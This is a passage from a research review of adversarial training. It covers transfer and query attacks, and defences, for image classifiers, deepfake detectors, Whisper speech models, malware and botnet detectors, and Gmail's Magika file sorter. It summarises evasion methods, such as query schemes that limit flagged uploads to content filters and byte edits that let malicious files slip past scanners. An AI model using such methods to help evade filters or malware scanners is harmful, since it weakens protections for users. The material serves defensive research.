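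The owner of a deployed system, however, does not get to choose S. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. If a defence covers only known changes, such attackers can infer which other changes to try. Retraining after each new attack, the approach of *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, limits the damage but leaves the system exposed until somebody notices the attack.

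The reply is right that an attack outside S doesn't refute a paper that claims robustness only within S. It is a much weaker reason to report no results outside S, because training within S can make a network less robust to other perturbations. ℓ∞ training cut the MNIST network's accuracy under rotations and shifts from 26.0% to 1.2%, and someone who chose an ImageNet network by its ℓ∞ score would have picked a training budget that made it less robust to fog and snow. A buyer needs to know about such side effects even if the designer never promised to prevent them. When the likely attacks have something in common, a better choice of S can gain more than 40 points with the same training method, as Wu and colleagues showed with rectangles.

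## Experiments that change what the attacker knows

Most attackers never see the weights of the model they want to fool, so a white-box test should underestimate how well the model resists them. An attacker with the weights could also have found any altered input in the allowed set S that fools the model in a black-box attack.

This argument compares two attackers of one model, but a defender has to choose between two models. Suppose a weak attack fools an undefended model on 5% of images and an adversarially trained one on 8%. A defender who faces only that attack is better off with the undefended model, even if a white-box attack would fool it on every image and the trained model on only half. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

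### Why adversarial examples transfer

An attacker can fool the earlier two-feature classifier, with score 2x₁ − x₂, by moving the input from (0.50, 0.60) to the corner (0.30, 0.80). Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst corner depends only on the signs of the weights. A substitute with score 1.2x₁ − 0.3x₂ has different weights but the same signs, so an attack on it ends at the same corner and fools the target too. If the substitute had the wrong sign for x₂, the attack would end at (0.30, 0.40), where the target still scores 0.20 and classifies the input correctly.

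When there are many features, an attack can work even if the substitute only partly agrees with the target. If 150,000 features matter equally and the substitute has the right sign for 60% of them, the attack shifts the target's score by 20% of the maximum, almost 80 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. A small part of the maximum shift usually fools an undefended network, so a rough substitute is enough. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand shifts close to the maximum, so the substitute has to match it much more closely.

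In neural networks, gradients take the place of the weights. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of adversarially trained networks resembled each other more than they resembled those of undefended networks, even across very different architectures. One of at least ten theories they list is that networks trained for the same task learn the same fragile patterns, which help predict the label but mean nothing to people.

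### Black-box attacks on defended networks

Djilani and colleagues also tested whether white-box scores are conservative, using ImageNet and a perturbation budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 90.1% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 but on only 2.9% against an adversarially trained one. Nine other transfer attacks did no better against the trained network. Square, which uses the target's own outputs, reached 16.1%, and AutoAttack, which also uses its weights, reached 43.8%. For this network, the white-box score therefore greatly understated the defence's value against attackers without the weights.

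Defences that ranked higher on the RobustBench leaderboard did not always resist transfer attacks better. One entry near the top, with 58.5% robust accuracy, combines a robust network with an undefended one. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training, whose robust accuracy was at most 38.1%. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the attackers' undefended substitute models resembled the undefended network in the combination.

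### Different data, architecture and class balance

The attackers in these tests still had the defender's training data. When Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tried to attack commercial systems, they did not know what data to train a substitute model on. Their paper, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, presents the DUMB framework, which varies three things an attacker may get wrong: the source of the data, the model architecture and the balance between classes. Each can match the defender's or not, which gives eight cases. Attacks on undefended networks mostly failed when the architectures differed.

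In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) added adversarial training to the framework. The tasks were to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women, with separate image collections from Bing and Google. They ran 13 attacks, six of them simple edits such as blurring, in more than 130,000 evaluations. They measured the benefit of adversarial training as the relative fall in an attack's success rate, so a fall from 50% to 20% counts as 60%.

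"Adaptive" training, which makes new adversarial examples as the network learns and gradually increases their budget, gave the best protection against strong attacks, cutting their success by up to 97% on the bicycle task. But across all the defences, training made the network easier to fool in 20.5% of tests. The table gives approximate failure rates for each method, calculated from the shares of failures that Marchiori and colleagues report. F1 measures accuracy on unaltered images.

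| Training examples | Tests where training backfired | Average relative loss when it did | Change in clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, rising budget ("curriculum") | 14% | 43% | +0.05% |
| FGSM and PGD, made on other architectures | 15% | 42% | −0.08% |
| PGD | 17% | 36% | +0.06% |
| FGSM and PGD | 18% | 43% | −4.26% |
| Made during training, rising budget ("adaptive") | 23% | 53% | +0.13% |
| FGSM | 27% | 34% | +0.02% |

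The curriculum method and training on examples from other architectures seem to offer the best trade-off. Both protected well, rarely backfired and reduced accuracy on clean images by almost nothing, and their examples can be computed in advance. Adaptive training needs more computation and has the largest losses when it fails, so it makes sense mainly where strong attacks are likely. Mixing FGSM and PGD examples from the network's own architecture was the only method that noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images.

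Architecture had the largest effect on how often adversarial training backfired. It backfired in about 25% of tests when attacker and defender used different architectures and about 11% when they used the same one. Whether their images came from the same search engine made almost no difference. Most failures were small in absolute terms, since 73% involved attacks that had fooled the undefended network less than 20% of the time. For example, a rise in an attack's success rate from 5% to 7% counts as a relative loss of 40%. Against the strongest attacks, the average loss was under 3%.

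These results come from forms of adversarial training that need little computation. The methods altered only a fifth of the training images, and all except the adaptive one computed the altered images beforehand. The fixed perturbation budget used in training, 0.2, was also more than six times the usual 8/255. Marchiori and colleagues built every gradient-based attack on an undefended network, so even in the case they call white-box, the attacker had not seen the defended network's weights.

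### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar pictures

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the framework to five detectors of manipulated faces. They trained all the detectors on FaceForensics++ and used undefended versions to build their attacks, which had an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255. They attacked pictures from FaceForensics++ and from a second collection, Celeb-DF-V2, which uses a face-swapping method absent from the training data. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the detectors got wrong, averaged over three attacks: PGD, FGSM and FPBA, which also alters the frequencies in a picture.

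| Training | Familiar pictures, same architecture | Familiar pictures, different architecture | New pictures, same architecture | New pictures, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| On FGSM examples | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| On PGD examples | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| On FPBA examples from several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
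| On all three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar kinds of pictures, the most varied training stopped nearly all the attacks, whichever architecture the attacker used. On new kinds, it did slightly worse than no defence, and FGSM training did much worse. The attacker used the same substitute models in both cases, and so knew no less about the detectors. Only the kind of picture changed, so the defence failed because the detectors' robustness did not extend far enough beyond their training data.

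Some of the errors on new pictures may be unrelated to the attacks. AUC measures how well the detectors rank fakes above genuine pictures, and guessing would score 50. On unaltered pictures, the detectors scored 95.4 for the familiar collection and 79.8 for the new one. Adversarial training did little harm to performance on unaltered pictures. The most varied training lowered AUC to 94.3 on the familiar collection and raised it to 82.9 on the new one.

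### Robust models as substitutes

An attacker who expects the target to be defended can craft adversarial examples on a defended substitute. Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests already suggested that this helps, since examples made on a defended copy of their CIFAR-10 network fooled the original network far more often than examples made on an undefended copy.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied this on a larger scale in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, then ran a transfer test on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with eight small networks as substitutes and 16 mostly larger ones as targets. Half the substitutes and half the targets were adversarially trained. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

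| Target | Unaltered pictures | Attack from undefended substitutes | Attack from adversarially trained substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training helped when the attacker used undefended substitutes, but when the substitutes were defended, it halved the target's accuracy compared with no defence. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks all learn to rely on meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so a change that disrupts those parts fools many of them. This explanation is plausible but untested, since their evidence is a small number of pictures showing which pixels influenced the networks.

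The attack budget was 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in training, so the reversal happened far outside S and does not contradict the claim that white-box scores are conservative. Djilani and colleagues ran a similar test at 4/255. Robust substitutes raised the success of one attack against a leading defended network from 1.3% to 12.6%, still less than half of AutoAttack's 26.0%. They also found that robust substitutes did 35 percentage points worse on average than ordinary ones against an undefended target, whereas Awad and colleagues found them somewhat better. Awad and colleagues used only mildly robust substitutes and allowed their attacks to make larger changes, either of which might explain the difference.

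Anyone who publishes the weights of a robust model therefore gives attackers a better tool against other people's robust models. Djilani and colleagues found that none of the designers of the top 20 ImageNet defences on RobustBench had considered this risk. Withholding the weights would probably achieve little, since an attacker can train a robust substitute with published methods. It would also prevent the independent tests that exposed so many weak defences. Defenders would do better to include published robust models among the substitutes they use to test their own models.

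The risk is greater when the private model is derived from a public one. Many organisations fine-tune a public speech recogniser, such as OpenAI's Whisper, on their own recordings and keep the weights secret. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) made nearly inaudible changes to recordings using only the public models. The changes raised the fine-tuned models' word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, averaged over four models and three languages. Adversarial training during fine-tuning lowered the error rate under attack to 42.8%, but raised the error rate on clean speech to 20.3%.

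Nafez and colleagues got better results by training for the weaker attacker. In one version, they made all the adversarial examples on the fixed public model instead of the model being trained. These are the word error rates for a medium-sized Whisper model in Polish:

| Fine-tuning | Clean speech | Attack made on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6% | 86.7% |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% |
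| Examples from the public model only | 11.0% | 22.4% |

The narrower defence was better on both counts, but it depends on the attacker not adapting. When the attacker used the same defence to train a substitute on other recordings, the error rate rose from 22.4% to 57.6%. The full TransferBreaker method, which also trains on examples made with the gradients of both models, limited this error rate to 44.1% and had an error rate of 12.0% on clean speech.

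### How answers replace gradients

A query attack needs no substitute model. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can try many small changes to the input, see whether each one lowers the score for the correct class, and use the results to estimate the gradient. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that the target already gets wrong and move towards the original until the label changes, which locates the boundary between the two classes. The attacker then takes small random steps from that point to see which directions lead to the wrong label, and averages those directions to choose the next move. Repeating the process brings the altered input closer to the original.

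The first attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) tested later attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries to reach a median change of 8/255, and RayS needed 328.

The total number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty when the target is a filter for banned content. Harmless uploads attract no attention, but every query the filter flags may count against the attacker's account. About half of HopSkipJump's queries and three quarters of RayS's (244 of 328) received the label the attacker wanted to avoid. Facebook's published rules at the time imposed a one-day posting restriction after seven violations, while users could upload 1,000 photographs to an album.

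Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by changing how the attack finds the boundary. The usual method repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. With 1,000 possible positions, this takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Moving one position at a time from the harmless side can take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same solution, in which someone with only one egg has to find the highest floor from which it survives a fall, and does so by starting at the bottom and going up.

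To reach a median change of 32/255 against a commercial filter for sexual images, the modified RayS attack needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged, while the original needed 225, 172 of them flagged. At seven flagged queries per account, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The changes were visible and four times the usual budget of 8/255. One reason they were so large may be that the filter accepts only ordinary 8-bit images, so the attack could not measure improvements smaller than 1/255.

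Adversarial training makes query attacks fail more often, but the evidence doesn't show how many flagged queries it adds. Djilani and colleagues report success rates within a fixed number of queries. Doubling that number raised the success rate of BASES, which combines queries with substitute models, from 13.8% to 14.1% against the defended ResNet-50. The rate for TREMBA, another combined attack, rose from 32.7% to 37.8%. Both attacks started from much higher rates than in the tests at 4/255, so these runs probably allowed larger changes to the images. In the same test, BASES succeeded on more than 99% of images against the undefended network, so a shortage of queries doesn't explain its low success rate against the defended one.

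### Whether weaker attackers justify the cost

Robustness inside S carries over to attackers with less knowledge if the inputs resemble the training data. Whether adversarial training is worth using against these attackers depends on how common attacks are. In tests by Awad and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 14 points on unaltered pictures and raised it by 15 points on attacks made using undefended substitutes. Attackers would therefore have to send almost half of all the pictures before the defended networks made fewer mistakes overall. For attacks within the training budget, the gain should be larger and the break-even point lower. A successful attack may also do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would justify the defence at a much lower rate of attack.

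Simpler measures can stop some of the same attackers. Suspending accounts after a few flagged queries makes query attacks harder and doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Djilani and colleagues also describe defences that add noise to queries or distort the confidence scores, although attackers who know about a defence can often adapt to it. None of these measures affects a pure transfer attack, in which the attacker sends the target nothing until the adversarial example is ready. The case for adversarial training is therefore strongest where attackers can obtain a close substitute for the target, as they can when a company fine-tunes a public model. Even there, the speech results suggest that training against the likely substitute can protect the model better, with less loss of accuracy, than training against an attacker who has the weights.

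## Experiments on text, network traffic and malware

Almost any small change to an image's pixel values produces another valid image, but small changes to programs, sentences and network traffic are more likely to make them invalid. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, point out that one misplaced byte will usually corrupt a program, and that a limit on the ℓp size of a change may have no practical meaning. The usual perturbation set therefore contains many inputs that attackers could not use. It also omits many usable ones, because attackers can alter malware heavily.

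### Feature space and problem space

Many classifiers work on a list of numbers, called features, that software extracts from the original object. A feature-space attack changes these numbers, whether or not a real object could produce the new values. A problem-space attack changes the real object, which must still work as intended.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the detection of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The features include the number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection, so the first must equal the product of the other two. Suppose a computer sends 5,000 bytes over 10 connections, or 500 bytes per connection. PGD changes each feature separately, and might produce 5,500 bytes, 9 connections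 and 450 bytes per connection. Nine connections of 450 bytes carry only 4,050 bytes, so no traffic could have these features. If the attacker sends 500 extra bytes over the same 10 connections, the average rises to 550 bytes per connection, whether or not that helps to fool the detector.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, use the term side-effect features for the unplanned feature changes caused by modifying a program. They compare these to the projection step in PGD. Clipping a pixel value is trivial, but an attacker usually cannot predict which other features will change when they modify a program. The conversion from program to features also has no gradient and cannot be inverted. Attackers therefore try many modifications and keep the ones that help, or use the classifier's gradient as a rough guide to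 which features to add.

The same difficulty is the main reason to think gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical. An attacker has to send such a detector real traffic and cannot give it a list of features directly. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a 2020 study of intrusion detectors by Tian and colleagues as evidence that standard attacks such as PGD produce impossible examples and so cannot properly measure robustness. Tian and colleagues designed an attack that respects relationships between pairs of features, but the rule about bytes and connections involves three features. Several other attacks on intrusion detectors also ignore some of the rules, and Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that altered botnet traffic itself.

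### Conditions for a realistic change

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four things that anyone designing a problem-space attack should specify:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can add, remove or edit. An attacker might be able to add code to a program but not safely remove any.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the object must still do. Tests can check, for example, that altered malware gives the same output as the original.
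- **Plausibility:** what would make the object look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** which simple clean-up steps the attack must survive, such as compressing an image or deleting unused code.

One earlier attack on Android malware added permissions to the file in which an app declares what it may access. The malware still worked, but a defender could detect the unused permissions and remove them before classifying the app.

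Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. For each feature that makes an app look harmless, the attack finds code containing that feature, along with everything the code needs to run. It only adds code, so the malicious part stays intact. The attack took a few minutes per app on average and evaded both DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector, and a hardened version that spreads its reliance over more features. The attacker had full knowledge of both detectors.

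Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a realistic attack on an object exists only if a feature-space attack exists within limits that cover every realistic change. A detector that resisted all feature-space changes within those limits would therefore also resist realistic attacks. This is the best theoretical argument for training on unrealistic examples, but the limits would have to be very wide. In the botnet example, a budget that lets each feature change by 10% covers an attacker who sends 500 extra bytes, but not one who sends 50,000.

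### Whether unrealistic examples protect against realistic attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the idea directly on three tasks. For each task, they trained one model on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, and another on realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack against both. The table shows robust accuracy under that attack.

| Task | No defence | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
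|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms and might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which swaps characters and might produce "pKorly executed comedy". Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a proofreading tool on the successful examples, and it filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, for one pass through the ordinary data and four passes through altered sentences.

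Training on character swaps helped, but much less than training on synonyms. Synonym training also helped against PWWS, another synonym attack, raising accuracy on film reviews from 12.2% to 27.5%. Even with the best defence, the model misclassified more than 80% of the reviews that TextFooler attacked.

Calling character swaps unrealistic assumes that the text is spell-checked before it reaches the classifier. Demetrio and colleagues list deliberate misspelling of suspicious words as a popular way to get past spam filters. For a filter without a spell check, DeepWordBug may be the more relevant attack.

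The botnet results were far better. No PGD example obeyed the known rules of network traffic, but training on PGD examples still stopped every attack by FENCE, which obeys those rules by changing one feature and then updating the others that depend on it. PGD training also reduced ordinary detection performance less than FENCE training did. On the Virut data, AUC (a ranking score where random guessing gets 50) fell from 80.0 to 78.8 with PGD and to 71.9 with FENCE.

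These perfect scores call for some caution. FENCE follows gradients, so masked gradients could have made it fail, and Dyrmishi and colleagues report no gradient-free attack on the botnet detectors. FENCE also modifies features rather than traffic itself. Its designers guarantee that traffic matching the modified features can exist, but this experiment did not send any. The Rbot detector was already poor, with an AUC of 63.5.

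For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which repeatedly changes a program and runs the results in an isolated environment to check that they still work. Training on AIMED examples raised accuracy by 19 percentage points, while training on PGD examples added less than one. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a feature-space attack that follows written rules about which features can change and how they relate. All its examples obeyed the rules, but training on them left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below the undefended model's, so obeying the rules was apparently not enough to make the examples resemble real modified malware.

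An AIMED example took 45.3 seconds to make on average, about 22,650 times as long as a PGD example. In the other tasks, FENCE took only about eight times as long as PGD, and TextFooler took less than five times as long as DeepWordBug.

### Why the results differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by how closely the unrealistic examples matched the realistic ones. They compared the direction in which each attack moves an input, how far it moves it, and which features it changes.

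They compared the directions of realistic and unrealistic changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. The average was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. To compare the size of changes across tasks, they divided the distance an input moved by its distance from the nearest real example that the model correctly placed in the attacker's target class. For malware, this ratio was about 42 with AIMED and 0.02 with PGD.

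The attacks also differed in which features they changed, though on botnet traffic PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, PGD changed almost every feature slightly, while MoEvA2 mainly changed byte frequencies. AIMED also changed many features that record which system functions a program uses.

This account fits the malware result well but does not explain why training worked so much better for botnets than for text. On the Neris traffic, training gave complete protection even though PGD's changes were about a quarter the size of FENCE's and the similarity in direction was 0.88. Protection was slight on film reviews, where the similarity was 0.89 and the changes were nearly equal in size. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that the variety of the examples also matters for text. In the model's internal representation of positive film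 reviews, TextFooler's examples were 72% more spread out than DeepWordBug's. That is plausible, but the study covered only three tasks and used a different kind of model for each, so it cannot show which kind of similarity matters most.

Limited variety would also explain why more unrealistic examples did not help, since the extra examples would expose the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended DeepWordBug training from 5 passes to 20 and increased the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, but neither change brought robustness closer to that of realistic training. They conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, they never will, but their experiments support this only up to about four times the original number. Making 6,000 PGD examples for malware takes about 12 seconds, while making 1,500 AIMED examples takes about 19 hours.

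The malware experiment was also a limited test of adversarial training. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradient for PGD to follow. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore made the PGD examples against a separate neural network, added them to the training data and retrained the forest once. Min-max training would have made new examples against each updated version of the detector. One batch of PGD examples made against another model gave almost no protection, but the experiment does not show how well full min-max training would work. In *From Testing to Defenses*, a 2025 account of the study for general readers, Dyrmishi warns that the findings for each task may not extend to other models, training methods or features.

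### Adversarial training on whole programs

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) adapted min-max training to malware detection, using features that record only whether something is present in a program. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks and found that adversarial training was the only defence adapted from image classification that worked well.

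Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), came much closer to full adversarial training on realistic examples. Their main detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's bytes directly. They trained it against three attacks that leave a program's behaviour unchanged:

- IPR rewrites instructions in equivalent ways, for example by replacing "add 24" with "subtract −24".
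- Disp moves blocks of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- Kreuk appends bytes to the end of the file.

All three attacks use the detector's gradients to choose among permitted changes. An IPR attack took 4,424 seconds on average, so one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues made the code faster, limited IPR and Disp to ten rounds when making training examples, and spread the work over 13 servers. A pass then took between one and ten days. The attacks used for testing could run up to 200 rounds.

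In the best cases, training on an attack cut its success rate from 90% to 5% for Disp, from 26% to 6% for IPR and from 84% to 30% for Kreuk. Choosing damaging changes was essential, since training on random Disp changes lowered that attack's success rate only to 78%, while comparable training on gradient-guided changes lowered it to 13%.

Training on Disp also helped against IPR and Kreuk, but training on IPR gave little protection against the other two. When Lucas and colleagues trained the network on all three attacks, it was also partly protected against a separate collection of modifications, such as renaming sections of a file. Its robust accuracy on these was 49%, compared with 23% for the original detector.

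They also trained the detector on files that no longer worked. Their Greedy method finds the bytes that most influence the detector's output and replaces them with misleading values, without checking whether the program still runs. Training on these files gave some protection against all three attacks but made the detector miss more ordinary malware.

The same group improved the method in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and called the new version GreedyBlock. They grouped the misleading bytes into one to five continuous blocks, because Disp and Kreuk also insert bytes in blocks. They altered fewer training files and added dropout, which randomly ignores part of the network or its input during training so that the network cannot rely on a few bytes.

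The table compares the most robust detector from each kind of training. The Disp and Kreuk attacks could enlarge each file by up to 5%. The detection rate is the share of unaltered malware that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files. Training time is the estimated total across all processors.

| Training | IPR success | Disp success | Kreuk success | Detection rate | Training time |
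|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | not given |
| IPR | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Disp | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Kreuk | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Greedy | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% | 2 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

GreedyBlock did better than training on all three realistic attacks, with about a sixteenth of the computation. This shows that malware detectors do not always have to train on working malware. It is compatible with Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation, because Lucas and colleagues designed the broken files to resemble the realistic attacks in the way that seemed to matter. Lucas and colleagues also made the examples against the current version of the detector, which Dyrmishi and colleagues did not do in their malware experiment.

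The size of GreedyBlock's advantage is uncertain. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 detectors with different settings and reported the one that did best on 100 malicious test files. Picking the best of so many detectors on the same small test tends to exaggerate the chosen detector's score. The table also doesn't separate the effect of the broken files from the effects of dropout and the other changes to training.

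Training against stronger attacks did not always help. When the 2023 team used Kreuk attacks that added up to 5% to the training files, instead of 1%, the detection rate on unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%. To avoid flagging harmless files, this detector needed a threshold so high that attacks became easier, and 94% of Kreuk attacks succeeded. Widening S to cover more of an attacker's options may therefore fail even when every example in S is realistic.

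### Detectors that adapt to new malware

Malware changes quickly, so a deployed detector needs regular retraining. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector that is updated every month with 500 newly labelled files. In their data, 27% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies it with a network originally trained on photographs.

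Li and colleagues ran two attacks. White-box PGD slightly changed the image's pixels, whether or not a working program could produce the result. MalGuise, a black-box query attack, changed the program itself by redirecting function calls through added code that does nothing useful. It used the detector's scores to choose which calls to redirect. The table averages results over five months and three settings of the detector's false-alarm rate.

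| Training | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 8/255, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

PGD training gave no reliable protection against MalGuise. The 10.2% in the table is the best average among six versions, and the worst was 15.0%. Results varied so much from month to month that the small improvement may be due to chance. PGD training also made the detector miss more ordinary malware. Training on MalGuise left the detector completely vulnerable to PGD, although this matters little if attackers can submit only working programs.

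Training on recent MalGuise examples more than halved the attack's success with almost no loss in detection. Adding examples made from older malware reduced the attack's success slightly further, but the detector then missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware, and total training time rose from 0.76 to 18.4 hours per month. Li and colleagues suggest that each MalGuise change is specific to one program, so changes to old malware are a poor guide to how attackers could disguise new malware.

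MalGuise was fairly weak against this detector even without a defence. In a check by Li and colleagues, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, which reads bytes directly. They think converting programs to images hides small, local changes from the network. Their success rates may also be lower than they would be for malware in general, because they attacked only files that all nine detectors had caught, and these tend to be the easiest to recognise.

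For defenders who expect both kinds of attack, Li and colleagues propose training a separate detector for each and flagging any file that either one flags, but they have not tested this. An attacker would have to fool both detectors with the same file, but two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files could together wrongly flag as many as 2%.

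## Deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) carried out the best-documented test of adversarial training for a deployed system. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, they attacked Magika, a neural network that recognises file types for Gmail, with Gmail's permission, and then helped to defend it. Gmail cannot run every malware scanner on every attachment, because the most thorough scanners are slow and expensive. It first compares a file with known malware, then identifies its type, partly using Magika, and sends it to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs.

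### An attack on Gmail's file sorting

Google says Magika sends 11% more files to specialised scanners than the company's older rules did. The network reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. Its designers never claimed that it could resist attack, and publicly invited people to send them adversarial examples.

The sorting step gives attackers a way to avoid the scanners. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, Gmail may send it to a scanner that does not look for malicious PDFs. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones, so anyone could compute gradients for the deployed model. Mucsányi and colleagues' objection that a white-box attacker could simply change the model's output does not apply, because the attacker had the weights and chose the file but had no access to Gmail's servers.

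Nasr and colleagues used the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tried different values for them, and kept the changes that misled Magika most. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes caused a wrong answer in 90% of cases when the files didn't have to keep working. When they tested seven common formats and allowed only changes that left a file working, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90%.

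To test the whole pipeline, the team sent a modified malicious PDF to another of its own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. This was a single demonstration under favourable conditions, since the team had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect. The team also had to get the PDF past other checks, in ways that might make a recipient less likely to open it.

### Why Gmail did not use adversarial training

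The team wanted to keep Magika public without helping people attack Gmail. The simplest option was for Gmail to use a private copy of the network, trained from a different random start. With ten changed bytes, adversarial examples made on one such copy fooled another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for an attacker who had the target's weights. But attackers who trained many copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them came close to the white-box success rate. Changing which parts of a file the network reads made attacks harder, but attackers who trained enough substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

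To test adversarial training, Nasr and colleagues trained a private copy of the model on ordinary files and on files altered to fool the public version. They tried budgets of 5, 10 and 15 changed bytes. Training made small changes less effective, but nearly all attacks that exceeded the training budget succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with a budget of 10 bytes, tripling the error rate, and to below 90% with a budget of 15, raising the error rate more than tenfold. In this service, even a small drop in accuracy affects millions of people.

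A larger budget would not have solved the problem, because changing 16 bytes of a malicious file is no harder for an attacker than changing 15. The team also noted that attackers could train their own substitute models adversarially, and did not pursue the method further.

This was a limited test of adversarial training because all the training examples came from the fixed public model and the attackers did not have the private model's weights. Nafez and colleagues had trained speech recognisers in a similar way, and the protection weakened considerably once the attacker adapted. Full min-max training against the private model would also have needed a budget, though it might have done better within it.

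Gmail instead adopted a defence based on a secret key. Before a file's bytes reach the network, Gmail scrambles them with one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten. One round leaves enough of each file type's pattern for the network to learn to recognise it from the scrambled bytes, but more rounds reduce accuracy sharply. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

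To test this defence, the team simulated an attacker who knows the method but not the key. They trained 512 substitute models with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. With 50 changed bytes, these attacks succeeded against the defended model 20% of the time. The original attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes, but that attacker had the weights. Comparing the two figures therefore overstates what the key contributes, because part of the improvement comes from keeping the new weights private.

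Nasr and colleagues state that an attacker with full access could still defeat the defence, and that an attacker who queried the defended model directly did better than one who relied on substitute models. They also concede that a determined attacker could change more than 50 bytes. They aimed to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the pipeline, which a defence can do without white-box robustness. The defence's key is the kind of replaceable secret that Carlini and colleagues allow a defender, although replacing it would require retraining the network.

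### How real attackers evade detection

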